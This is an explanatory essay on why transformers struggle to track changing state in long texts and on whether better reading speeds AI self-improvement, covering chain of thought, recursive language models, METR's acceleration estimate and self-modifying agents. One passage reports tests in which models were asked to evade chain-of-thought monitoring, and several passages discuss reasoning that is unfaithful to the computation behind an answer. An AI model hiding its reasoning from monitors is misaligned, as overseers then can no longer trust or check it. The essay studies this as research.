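Earlier proofs in complexity theory showed that a transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of fixed depth, even if the circuits grow wider with the input. Following five balls through any sequence of swaps is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits may also grow slowly deeper. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as is widely conjectured, no fixed-depth transformer that answers without intermediate steps can give the right answer for every number of swaps.

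Merrill and colleagues prove the same limit for S4 and Mamba, two state-space models. These networks carry a running state from token to token, but the updates they allow are too simple for this problem. An older recurrent network can solve it with a single layer.

The limit concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it matters less for real texts. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can handle this kind of tracking if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The small models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained used such a method, combining instructions in blocks that double in size with each layer. A million swaps would take about 20 doublings, so 80 layers could be enough. When a large model loses track after seven changes to a box, it probably has enough layers but did not learn during training a method that uses them well.

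### What written steps make possible

If the model writes "C B A D E" after the first swap, those letters enter the first layer as new input, so the next pass starts from the new order instead of working it out again. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that writing intermediate steps expands what a transformer can compute, and that the size of the gain depends on the number of steps.

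Their proof for problems like the five balls follows the table above. At each step, the network attends to the state it has just written and to the next instruction in the input, applies that single swap to the state and writes the result. For n instructions it needs n + 1 steps, the last of which gives the answer.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
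| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with very little memory (the class L) |
| About n | Any problem that requires tracking a fixed number of states, including the five balls |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

The general result, for t(n) written steps, is

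TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve using t(n) chain-of-thought steps on an input of length n. It includes every problem that a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, can solve in t(n) steps. Every problem in the set can be solved with at most about t(n) + log n units of memory.

For a novel of 150,000 tokens, log n is only about 17, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that so few steps help solve. In the worst case, then, a short paragraph of reasoning can't replace working through the text, and the written reasoning has to grow with the number of changes.

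The positive results assume an idealised transformer in which each attention head spreads its weight equally over the positions it selects, numerical precision increases slightly as the text grows, and each layer can normalise chosen parts of its input separately. The proofs show that suitable weights exist but, as Merrill and Sabharwal stress, not that training would find them.

### When the bottleneck is communication

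A second theory attributes the difficulty to limits on how much information can pass between positions. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) imagine cutting a text at an arbitrary point. The network can pass on a message of *a* bits about the first part, computed without seeing the rest, and can also look back at *b* individual tokens. They call a problem easy if fixed values of *a* and *b* are enough for texts of any length, and hard if the values must grow with the text.

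A network can easily find one negative hotel review among many positive ones, because it can look back at that one review. Deciding whether most reviews are positive is hard, because the message has to include a count. The count takes about 10 bits for 1,000 reviews, and the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of reviews.

The two theories often predict that a network will fail different tasks when it answers immediately. The entries in the middle column assume the standard conjectures about complexity classes.

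| Task, for texts of any length | Limited depth | Limited communication |
|---|---|---|
| Find the one negative review | Possible | Easy |
| Decide whether most reviews are positive | Possible | Hard |
| Follow five balls through swaps | Impossible | Easy |
| Decide whether a chain of links connects two nodes of a graph | Impossible | Hard |

The order of the balls is easy to communicate because there are only 120 possibilities, which fit into 7 bits. This message is a running record of the text, and a larger situation needs a longer record. The locations of forty objects in twenty rooms would take 173 bits, however many moves the novel reports. Schnabel and colleagues let the network do unlimited computation on each side of the cut, so their theory doesn't account for the work needed to keep the record up to date.

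Versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 100 examples of each problem at each length without writing out their reasoning. Most models did well on the easy problems at every length. On the hard ones, accuracy dropped quickly as the length increased, and with 200 items no model did better than guessing. The same pattern appeared with real hotel reviews, although a model could classify each review correctly when given that review alone.

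The results fit the theory, but the explanation is incomplete. A count of 200 reviews needs only 8 bits, while each position in a large model has a vector of thousands of numbers. The theory can explain the failures only if the network can reliably use no more than a tiny part of that capacity. Schnabel and colleagues conjecture that this is so but do not know why.

In theory, chain of thought removes the bottleneck. A message of 2 bits and a look back at 3 tokens are then enough to solve any problem a computer can solve. The model writes out the complete state of the computation after every step, so each new step needs only a few items from the text so far, but the number of steps can be impractically large.

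In practice, the length of the reasoning mattered. When the researchers asked the ordinary models to reason in about 250 words, accuracy on the hard problems rose modestly, mostly for short inputs. With no limit, OpenAI's o3 did extremely well and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly as well, but they sometimes wrote more than 10,000 tokens for a problem with at most a few hundred items. Both models had presumably also learned to use reasoning steps in training, so the extra length may not fully explain their success.

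### Chain of thought on long inputs

An early experiment found that writing out reasoning steps did little to stop models from losing accuracy on long inputs. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) tested five models on true-or-false questions that required combining two facts, such as which room a person is in and what the room's floor is made of, and then added irrelevant text. Average accuracy fell from 92 percent to 68 percent when the input reached only 3,000 tokens.

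Asking the models to reason step by step raised most scores, but by about the same amount at every input length, so accuracy still fell as inputs got longer. The benefit grew with input length only for GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemini Pro's accuracy on the longer inputs.

The written steps got worse as the inputs grew. The models more often left out one of the two facts, and some gave the answer before the reasoning. Both problems were associated with wrong answers. A chain of thought can combine only the facts the model has found, so it doesn't help much when the model misses one.

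Those models had not been trained to reason at length, and such training affects how much written reasoning helps. *LooGLE v2* (2025) found that prompting models to think step by step brought no consistent gain on long real-world texts, although it helped with structured tasks such as financial calculations. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), models trained to reason in writing improved significantly when they did so, but prompting did not help every model without that training.

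The clearest comparisons test the same model with reasoning switched on and off. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports this comparison on RULER, a set of mostly retrieval tasks. Averaged over all lengths, Qwen3-14B scored 94.6 percent without reasoning and 90.1 percent with it. At 128,000 tokens, reasoning lowered its score from 85.1 to 79.0 percent. Qwen3-32B's score dropped less at that length, from 85.6 to 83.5 percent. The Qwen team suspects that reasoning adds little to retrieval and may interfere with it. The limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens may also have cut some answers short.

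*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) compares reasoning settings for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models have to find particular sequences in long lists of words. In some versions, raising the token limit for reasoning and answer, up to 128,000 tokens, greatly improved results. But it made hardly any difference when the researchers scattered decoys, sequences that were almost correct, across the list. Accuracy recovered when the same decoys were grouped near the target. Evidently, the models could reject the decoys once they were looking at the right region, but writing more hardly helped them find it.

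Longer reasoning also does little to help models answer questions about what characters in a story believe. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that changing the reasoning effort of GPT models had a negligible effect on accuracy. For open models, capping the reasoning could improve accuracy. On one set of stories, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with a cap of 1,000 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter model with a cap of 2,000. Models often reason longer on hard questions, which by itself would make long reasoning look harmful, but here the experiment controlled the length directly. Answering questions about these stories probably requires noticing who saw what, rather than working through many steps that depend on each other.

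A model can run out of tokens on tasks that need many steps. *LEAPS* (2026) includes a long-text version of the ball problem, in which a model follows cups as they change places on numbered tables. In one example with 128,000 tokens of input, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model wrote out the swaps one by one and reached its limit before it could answer. The main experiments allowed 16,000 extra tokens, an eighth of the input's length. Raising the allowance from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped on many-step tasks but changed little on simple recall.

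*Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that irrelevant context shortens a model's written reasoning, even without an instruction to be brief. A model may therefore write the least on long inputs, even though the theorems suggest that these require the most written reasoning.

### Recursive Language Models

Chain of thought adds to a context window that the text may already fill. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, instead keep the text outside the window and let the model read it through programs. The procedure has five steps:

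1. The scaffold stores the text as a variable in a Python session. It tells the main model, called the root, only how long the text is, how it begins and how to access it.
2. The root writes code that searches the text, looks at samples or cuts it into pieces.
3. The code can send any piece to another call of a language model, together with a question. That call starts with an empty window, sees only what the code sends, and returns its answer to the session.
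4. The session keeps all the results in variables. The root sees only a shortened version of what the code prints, so its window fills slowly.
5. The root writes more code until it puts a result into a variable named "Final", whose contents become the answer.

To count the spam in 100,000 messages, for example, the root could write a loop that has the model judge 200 messages at a time and then adds up the 500 counts.

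Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 as the root, and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered most of the calls. The tasks were questions about code repositories, research questions whose answers draw on several of 1,000 documents, the classification and counting tasks from Oolong, and a version of Oolong that asks for pairs of entries. The last is very demanding because 1,000 entries form almost half a million pairs. The levels in the table show how deeply calls can be nested, and scores are in percent.

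| Method | Code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Research (6 to 11 million) | Oolong (131,000) | Oolong pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, no further calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, one level | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
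| Recursive model, three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the research questions because the documents did not fit into its context window of 272,000 tokens. The recursive version, with one level of calls, answered 91.3 percent of the questions correctly at an average cost of $0.99 per question. Having GPT-5-mini read all the documents would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75 per question.

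Much of this success came from keeping the text outside the context window rather than from recursion. With the text in a file, OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did slightly better on the research and code questions. The comparison with summaries is also uneven, because Zhang and colleagues used the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write the summaries to save money.

The pairs tasks are the best evidence for the recursive method. Their text fills only an eighth of GPT-5's context window, yet GPT-5 alone found almost nothing, even though it could reason in writing. The tasks were hard because they required a lot of work, including writing a long answer, and loops in code can do that work and produce the answer. On the standard Oolong tasks, further model calls also mattered, since GPT-5 as the root model scored lower without them than it did alone. Code can count labels, but a language model has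 to interpret each entry.

More levels did not help every model. With Qwen3-Coder as the root, the Oolong score fell from 48 percent with one level to 26 percent with two. The model often made programming errors, and each further level repeated them.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested the method on two other open models, using 20 questions per condition and a single run. DeepSeek v3.2's score on Oolong rose from zero to 42.1 percent, but Wang traced the zero to wrongly formatted answers, so the gain does not reflect better reading. Kimi K2's score fell from 86.6 to 60.0 percent. On a plain needle test, both models scored 100 percent without the method, but 85 and 90 percent with it, and DeepSeek's time per question rose from 3.6 to 89 seconds.

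In one of its errors, DeepSeek answered from its training instead of from the text. The task was to find certain "magic numbers" hidden in the input. With two levels of calls, the model gave 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

The models in both studies are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, but the method is likely to remain useful for collections too large for a million-token window. Training can also improve how well a model uses the method. Zhang and colleagues trained the small Qwen3-8B on examples of a larger model acting as the root, and its scores rose by a median of 28.3 percent on tasks unrelated to the training examples.

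### Summaries, notes and memory files

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a simple way to compare methods for handling long records. If x is everything the model has read and written so far, Π(x) is the part available to it at the next step. In a recursive model, Π(x) is the text of the current subproblem. A parent call receives only a subproblem's answer, not the steps that produced it. Other choices of Π keep the most recent text, retrieve relevant passages or replace old text with a summary.

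When an agent's context window fills, the usual way to keep it running is compaction, which replaces old text with a summary. The model has to choose what to keep before it is clear what later steps will need. For example, an agent might read that an invoice template uses a saved balance, but record only that the invoices work. If it later changes the balance from dollars to cents, the summary won't show that the template uses it. Each new summary can also lose more detail. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, summaries worked fairly well for research questions, which depend on a few documents, but hardly improved on GPT-5 alone when nearly every line mattered.

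OpenAI introduced a different method in Codex, its coding agent, when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra can keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and it can search the earlier windows. If it did not write down why a repair failed, it can still look up the original test result. It can also retrieve the invoice template, but only if it searches for it. OpenAI released the feature as an experiment and gave no scores comparing it with compaction, so how much it helps is unknown.

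A result on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar game-like environments, suggests that keeping earlier work can help a lot. Willison reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent for $19,000 with OpenAI's own scaffold, and 62.7 percent for $26,000 with the test's default scaffold. OpenAI's scaffold both preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the comparison does not show how much each contributes. The environments are not texts, although the model has to remember what it has learned about them.

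Anthropic reports that access to a memory file improved Claude Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often. Both models had the same kind of file, so the difference must come from what they wrote in it or how they used it. Without the underlying scores, we can't tell whether the gain was large in absolute terms. But the stronger model gained more from its notes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that notes simply make up for a model's weakness.

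### Internal, or on the page

An internal model of a text has to be in the network's activations, so the line "C B E D A" in a chain of thought is not part of one. A recursive model that answers a question about ten million tokens also has no internal model of the whole collection, because no single call processes all of it. The whole system, including its variables and files, may still hold an organised record of the text, which may be enough for someone who only wants correct answers about a contract.

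Written notes reduce how much a network must represent at once, but it still has to understand each passage well enough to write a correct note. To record that a clause on page 90 cancels one on page 12, it must recognise the conflict, either from its activations or by rereading. It also has to judge what will matter later. Notes do little for facts that nobody thought to connect, such as two events in a novel that contradict each other by mistake.

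The four conditions for an internal model also apply to notes, where they are easier to check than in activations. Anyone can read the notes and see whether they are correct, up to date and consistent. A researcher can also easily test whether the notes influence the answer, for example by changing "C B E D A" to "C B A D E" halfway through a model's reasoning and seeing whether the final answer moves ball A accordingly. If the answer stays the same, the model was getting it from somewhere else.

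That can happen because written reasoning is not always faithful to the computation that produced the answer. When Levy and colleagues' models gave the answer first, the reasoning that followed could not have contributed to it. In Karpinska and colleagues' test on new novels, models often gave faulty explanations for claims that they had judged correctly. Some of those models may have guessed, and others may have represented the story better than they explained it. Either way, the explanations would have misled a reader who took them as reports of what the models understood.

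The steps a transformer writes can differ from the computation behind its answer, because later positions attend to the activations at each written word, and these can carry information that the word does not express. The model may therefore have represented a fact that is missing from the transcript. It also may not have relied on a line it wrote, even if that line is correct.

There is reason to trust the transcript more on long tasks whose steps depend on one another. Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and a result at the top can return to the bottom only through a written token. If a task needs more consecutive steps than the network has layers, some intermediate results have to pass through the text, although not necessarily in words that a person would understand. On an easy task, the network can do all the work internally, so the text need not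 reflect that work.

When OpenAI explicitly asked models to evade monitoring in tests, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to Astra being better able to control what it writes on simpler tasks and to solve problems with fewer written steps. On complex tasks, Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed. These tests do not measure how often Astra's ordinary reasoning misdescribes what it does.

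When a model needs fewer written steps, more of the work takes place in its activations. The model could have a better internal model of the text, holding and updating states inside the network that an older model had to write down. It could equally be using more efficient lookups or shortcuts learned in training. Readers cannot tell which from the transcript, because the missing steps are the ones they would need to see. To find out, researchers would have to probe and alter the activations of a model like Astra, which outsiders cannot do.

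## What reading ability shows about self-improvement

An AI system can improve its own abilities, or those of its successors, by training on its own output, rewriting its scaffold or doing AI research. These forms of self-improvement depend on reading in different ways. Training on its own answers about long documents can make a model a better reader. To rewrite its scaffold, a system has to read and change one program. To do AI research, it has to understand code, papers and experiment logs, and decide what to try next.

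### Training on one's own answers

When a model answers the same question about a long text many times, some of the answers are often right even if its usual answer is wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve in Long-context Reasoning*, used this to train models without answers from people or from a stronger model. Their method, SEALONG, has four steps:

1. Take a question whose answer depends on several Wikipedia articles, and mix those articles with unrelated ones to make a text of 4,000 to 31,000 tokens.
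2. Have the model answer the question 32 times, each time making a plan before working through it.
3. Score each answer by how closely its meaning matches that of the others.
4. Train the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to a randomly chosen low-scoring one.

The score of an answer y is

s(y) = (1/N) Σ u(y, y*),

where the sum runs over the N sampled answers y*, and u is the similarity between two answers as measured by a small separate network. Correct answers should resemble one another because they draw on the same passages and follow similar steps, while mistakes vary.

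Suppose the question asks where a film's director was born. If the model identifies the right director and gives the correct birthplace, Lyon, in 20 of the 32 answers, and makes different mistakes in the other 12, an answer that names Lyon will score highest. But if it confuses the director with someone of the same name in 20 answers, the method will train it to repeat that mistake.

The researchers built 2,048 training examples in this way and tested the models on five sets of questions about long documents. The table gives the average percentage of responses that contained the correct answer.

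| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.0 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 | 55.0 |

GPT-4o scored 54.4 percent on the same questions, slightly below the trained Llama model. Llama's answers grew only from 289 to 295 tokens on average, so its gain did not come from longer answers having more chances to include the right words.

The training seems to have made an existing ability more reliable. Given 128 attempts per question, the untrained Llama model answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly at least once. About 1,000 training examples produced most of the gain, which Li, Yang and colleagues also take as a sign that the model was not learning a new skill. On MuSiQue, the question set that supplied the training examples, asking the untrained model to plan first raised its score from 33.0 to 49.5 percent. Training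 then added less, raising the score to 58.5 percent.

Scoring answers by agreement also limits how much the method can improve a model. Taking more than 32 samples brought little further benefit on most of the question sets, because the scoring did not reliably pick out the best answers from a larger group. When the model instead rated 16 of its own answers to MuSiQue questions and chose among them, it was right 51.5 percent of the time, compared with 56.0 percent when the answer was chosen by agreement. The experiments only covered models of up to 14 billion parameters and inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, and the training questions could be answered from a few passages without understanding the whole text.

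Checking answers gives a stronger training signal than comparing them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed a check. Epoch AI argues, in an essay on very long contexts, that models can help supply both the tasks and the checks. Kimi K2's developers, for instance, used language models to generate artificial tools, tasks and transcripts for its training. A model has to read a long output carefully to check it, so better reading could improve training. This loop should work best for code, where running the program usually shows whether it is correct. To check a claim about what a character in a novel secretly wants, a model has to understand the story as well as the model that made the claim does.

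### Rewriting the scaffold

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody had a feasible way to build one before language models could act as agents. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

The system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it selects some of them as parents, and each parent edits a copy of its own code. The system runs the new agents on programming tasks, adds those that still work to the archive and discards the rest. Because it keeps more than the current best agent, a change that brings no immediate gain can still lead to an improvement several generations later.

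The system's best agent improved from solving 20 percent of the real programming problems in SWE-bench to solving 50 percent, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The system's changes to its own code included better editing tools and better handling of long context windows. The underlying language model stayed the same, so its activations for a given input did too. The gains came from the input the scaffold gave the model and how the scaffold used the output.

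Other systems vary the procedure. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine decides which agents to develop further using a measure based on clades, groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. Live-SWE-agent changes its tools while working on a problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change how it selects parents or maintains its archive, whereas Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure that produces their changes.

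Like the agents in MirrorCode, such a system can rely on tests instead of understanding its whole program well. Success shows that a model can read enough of its own code to find some useful edits. The archive lets the system keep improving even though many edits fail.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on AI research done by AI is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on eleven weeks of work inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

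| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

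According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change. METR considers both the overall figure and the share due to AI very uncertain. The estimate applies mainly to tasks with clear right answers.

Outsiders can see that the index rose faster, but they have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important step, which is that AI is the main reason. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

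The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the acceleration that METR measured (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, comment from November 2026). It could be the gain from training models to reason in writing, which reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained this way. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but did so by a similar factor in late 2025.

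METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it disagrees about what has kept progress fast since then. If AI assistance is the cause, progress should keep speeding up as the assistants get better, whereas a one-time change in training should lead to a faster but steady pace. A year of data is too short to tell which is right. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the public points and found that they also fit well with a sudden jump at Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace.

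In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 remained well below its human researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy as two conditions: progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it might meet the threshold imminently. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

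Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the threshold had already been crossed, based on the observed figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the models of July 2026 had crossed the threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that those models posed little catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's September judgement is consistent with METR's estimate. A model that could not replace a researcher can still write most of the code, run experiments overnight and summarise the results, leaving the researcher more time for decisions. Faster research at Anthropic is therefore evidence about people and models working together. It is weaker evidence that a model could carry out a research programme alone, which is what many people mean by self-improvement.

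### Choosing experiments and judging results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of the work that is still left to people. It gave models eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or defending a model against hostile prompts. The model being tested, called the Researcher, described each experiment in words. A separate agent, the Coder, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The Researcher never saw the code. It had 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 processor, and up to 120 hours of real time, to get the best score it could.

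At least two human experts worked on each problem under the same conditions, and their best attempt became the standard. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how quickly they reached them, has doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. Models are quickly getting faster at reaching results that an expert could also reach, but are improving much more slowly at going beyond those results.

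Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having Claude Fable 5 compare 540 of the models' chosen solutions with the published literature. It found no new components in them, or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The experts' solutions contained none either, which makes this weaker evidence against the models. Forty hours on one processor may be too little to produce a new idea, or the problems may reward skilful combination of known methods.

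The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. Training the same network twice gives slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be due to chance. The strongest human experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller gain. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.5 fell by about half, although the drop could be due to chance because there were so few problems.

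Another benchmark, TASTE, tests whether a model can pick the better of two research proposals. Anthropic built it from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and estimates that human researchers agree with its labels 77 percent of the time. Fable 5 did best of the models tested, matching the labels 48 percent of the time with little reasoning and 60 percent with the most. Guessing would match about half the labels, so even with long reasoning the model had learned only part of what researchers look for. The labels are opinions, and nobody ran the proposed studies to see which ones succeeded.

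In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks that its own staff had done and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of the employee standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two have nearly equal scores on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

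On Epoch AI's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Choosing the key finding from a long set of results is similar to summarising a novel well, because both require deciding what matters to the whole. A model may retrieve every result correctly and still fail at this. The tasks come from one organisation, but they resemble ordinary research more closely than automatically scored benchmarks do.

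### From better reading to faster progress

Someone who sees better reading as a step towards self-improvement could argue as follows:

- AI research requires a grasp of large bodies of code, papers and experiment logs.
- Models can now achieve this grasp.
- A lack of it is one of the main things holding research back.
- The better models that result will improve research further, so the gains compound.

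Cotra and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argue that gains could compound, but they rely on METR's overall figures, not on reading ability. Clark thinks MirrorCode shows models orienting themselves in unfamiliar environments, which supports the claim about what models can do.

*TasteVal* shows that a system can divide the large-scale understanding that self-improvement plausibly requires between two roles. The Researcher proposed good experiments from written reports alone, while the Coder handled the program. Jaffe and Sherburn also had Claude Opus 4.8 do both jobs, with full access to its own code and logs. This brought no measurable advantage. The multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the work was split, a difference well within the margin of error. Dividing the work may be harder at a company training its largest models, which has far more code with far more connections between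 the parts.

Whether models have the required grasp of a long text depends on whether they must form it while reading or can form it later, in response to a question. They retrieve passages from a million tokens almost perfectly and can rebuild programs of thousands of lines, but probes of smaller models suggest that they often work out the state of a situation only when asked about it. This may not matter for the argument, because a researcher who asks why a training run failed needs the right answer, whether the model identified the cause while reading the log or afterwards. It matters more when nobody knows what to ask. Noticing that two experiments reported months apart cannot both be right is like finding a plot hole, and older models did poorly at that even in stories of a few thousand words.

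The claim about what holds research back is weaker. If a researcher spends a share p of the working day on reading, then making all reading instantaneous can raise output by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − p),

as long as the rest of the work takes as long as before. With p at 30 percent, the limit is about 1.4. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled the same kind of limit for coding. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and cannot replace the other half, unlimited coding speed at most doubles the output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and a model that reads well can also help with planning and interpretation. The limit then applies to whatever work AI still cannot speed up.

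Computing power is a further limit. Cotra's calculation of how much AI must be helping Anthropic makes the point clearly, although Cotra uses it to argue that the help is very large. Progress in AI comes partly from more computing power for training and partly from better algorithms. If the supply of computing power grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to arrive more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra puts the required factor at roughly 2 to 3. Finding those algorithms takes both research labour L and computing power for experiments K. In a simple model in which both matter equally, the rate of discovery R follows

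R ∝ √(L × K).

If K is unchanged, raising R by a factor of 2 to 3 requires labour to rise by the square of that, a factor of 4 to 9. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research moves faster, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. This agrees with the estimate but only weakly supports it, because people may misjudge how long the work would have taken without AI.

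Under the same formula, better reading alone might contribute little. If it doubled the useful labour of every researcher, the rate of discovery would rise by about 41 percent (a factor of √2), and overall progress would rise by less. But the equal weights are an assumption, and a model that reads the literature well could also save computing power by ruling out experiments that others have already tried.

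### Whether the gains compound

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that extending the current trend puts full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one, less than a year away. Cotra's extrapolation is similar. Both treat this as a naive projection, and Mowshowitz allows that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

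In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the self-improvement loop into three links. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. The gains can compound without more computing power only if the whole loop is strong enough to make up for discoveries becoming harder.

Davidson thinks METR's results greatly strengthen the case that better models supply more labour. They are weaker evidence about how far extra labour can go without extra computing power. A doubling of progress shows that experiments were not already a hard limit, but they could become one later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger models, so researchers could not find or use them without training at that scale. Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than expected, and that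 an explosive acceleration afterwards is somewhat more likely than before but far from inevitable.

The kind of judgement that models lack could also slow the self-improvement loop. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) says research teams have to predict two things. The first is whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to a large model. Teams get regular feedback on this, so AI can quickly learn to predict it. The second is whether a gain on the chosen measure makes the model more useful in the real world, which takes longer to find out and is easier to get wrong.

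In ronbodkin's model, AI that outperforms the top human experts arrives in June 2027 if both abilities improve equally fast. If the judgement of real-world value improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. The slower rate is ronbodkin's assumption, so the dates show how much the forecast depends on that rate but are weak evidence of when such AI will arrive. *TasteVal* is consistent with the assumption, because the models it tested did well with a clear score to pursue and apparently worse without one.

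Better reading probably strengthens the first link in Davidson's loop by letting models take on more of the labour. The size of this effect is unknown because no public figures separate it from the effects of coding ability, mathematical ability or running many agents at once. For example, a rise in Anthropic's index could equally come from models that hold an accurate picture of a whole codebase or from models that search quickly and test everything.

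### Whether understanding has to last

A sceptic can accept that AI speeds up research and still doubt that it will improve itself for long without people. The activations that hold any internal model of a text disappear when the session ends, and the next session starts from the same weights. If the language model pieces together each answer only when asked, it may never form a unified picture that it could keep. A human researcher who has spent a year on a codebase remembers which repairs failed and has a sense of where problems will appear. On this view, an AI system that cannot build up understanding this way will keep solving separate problems without becoming a better researcher.

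The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a related reason for expecting slower progress in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He argued that people become valuable at work by learning from their mistakes, and that language models do not improve on the job as people do. They lack continual learning, the ability to acquire knowledge and skills after training has ended. Patel has since become much less sceptical about the pace. In November 2026, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics.

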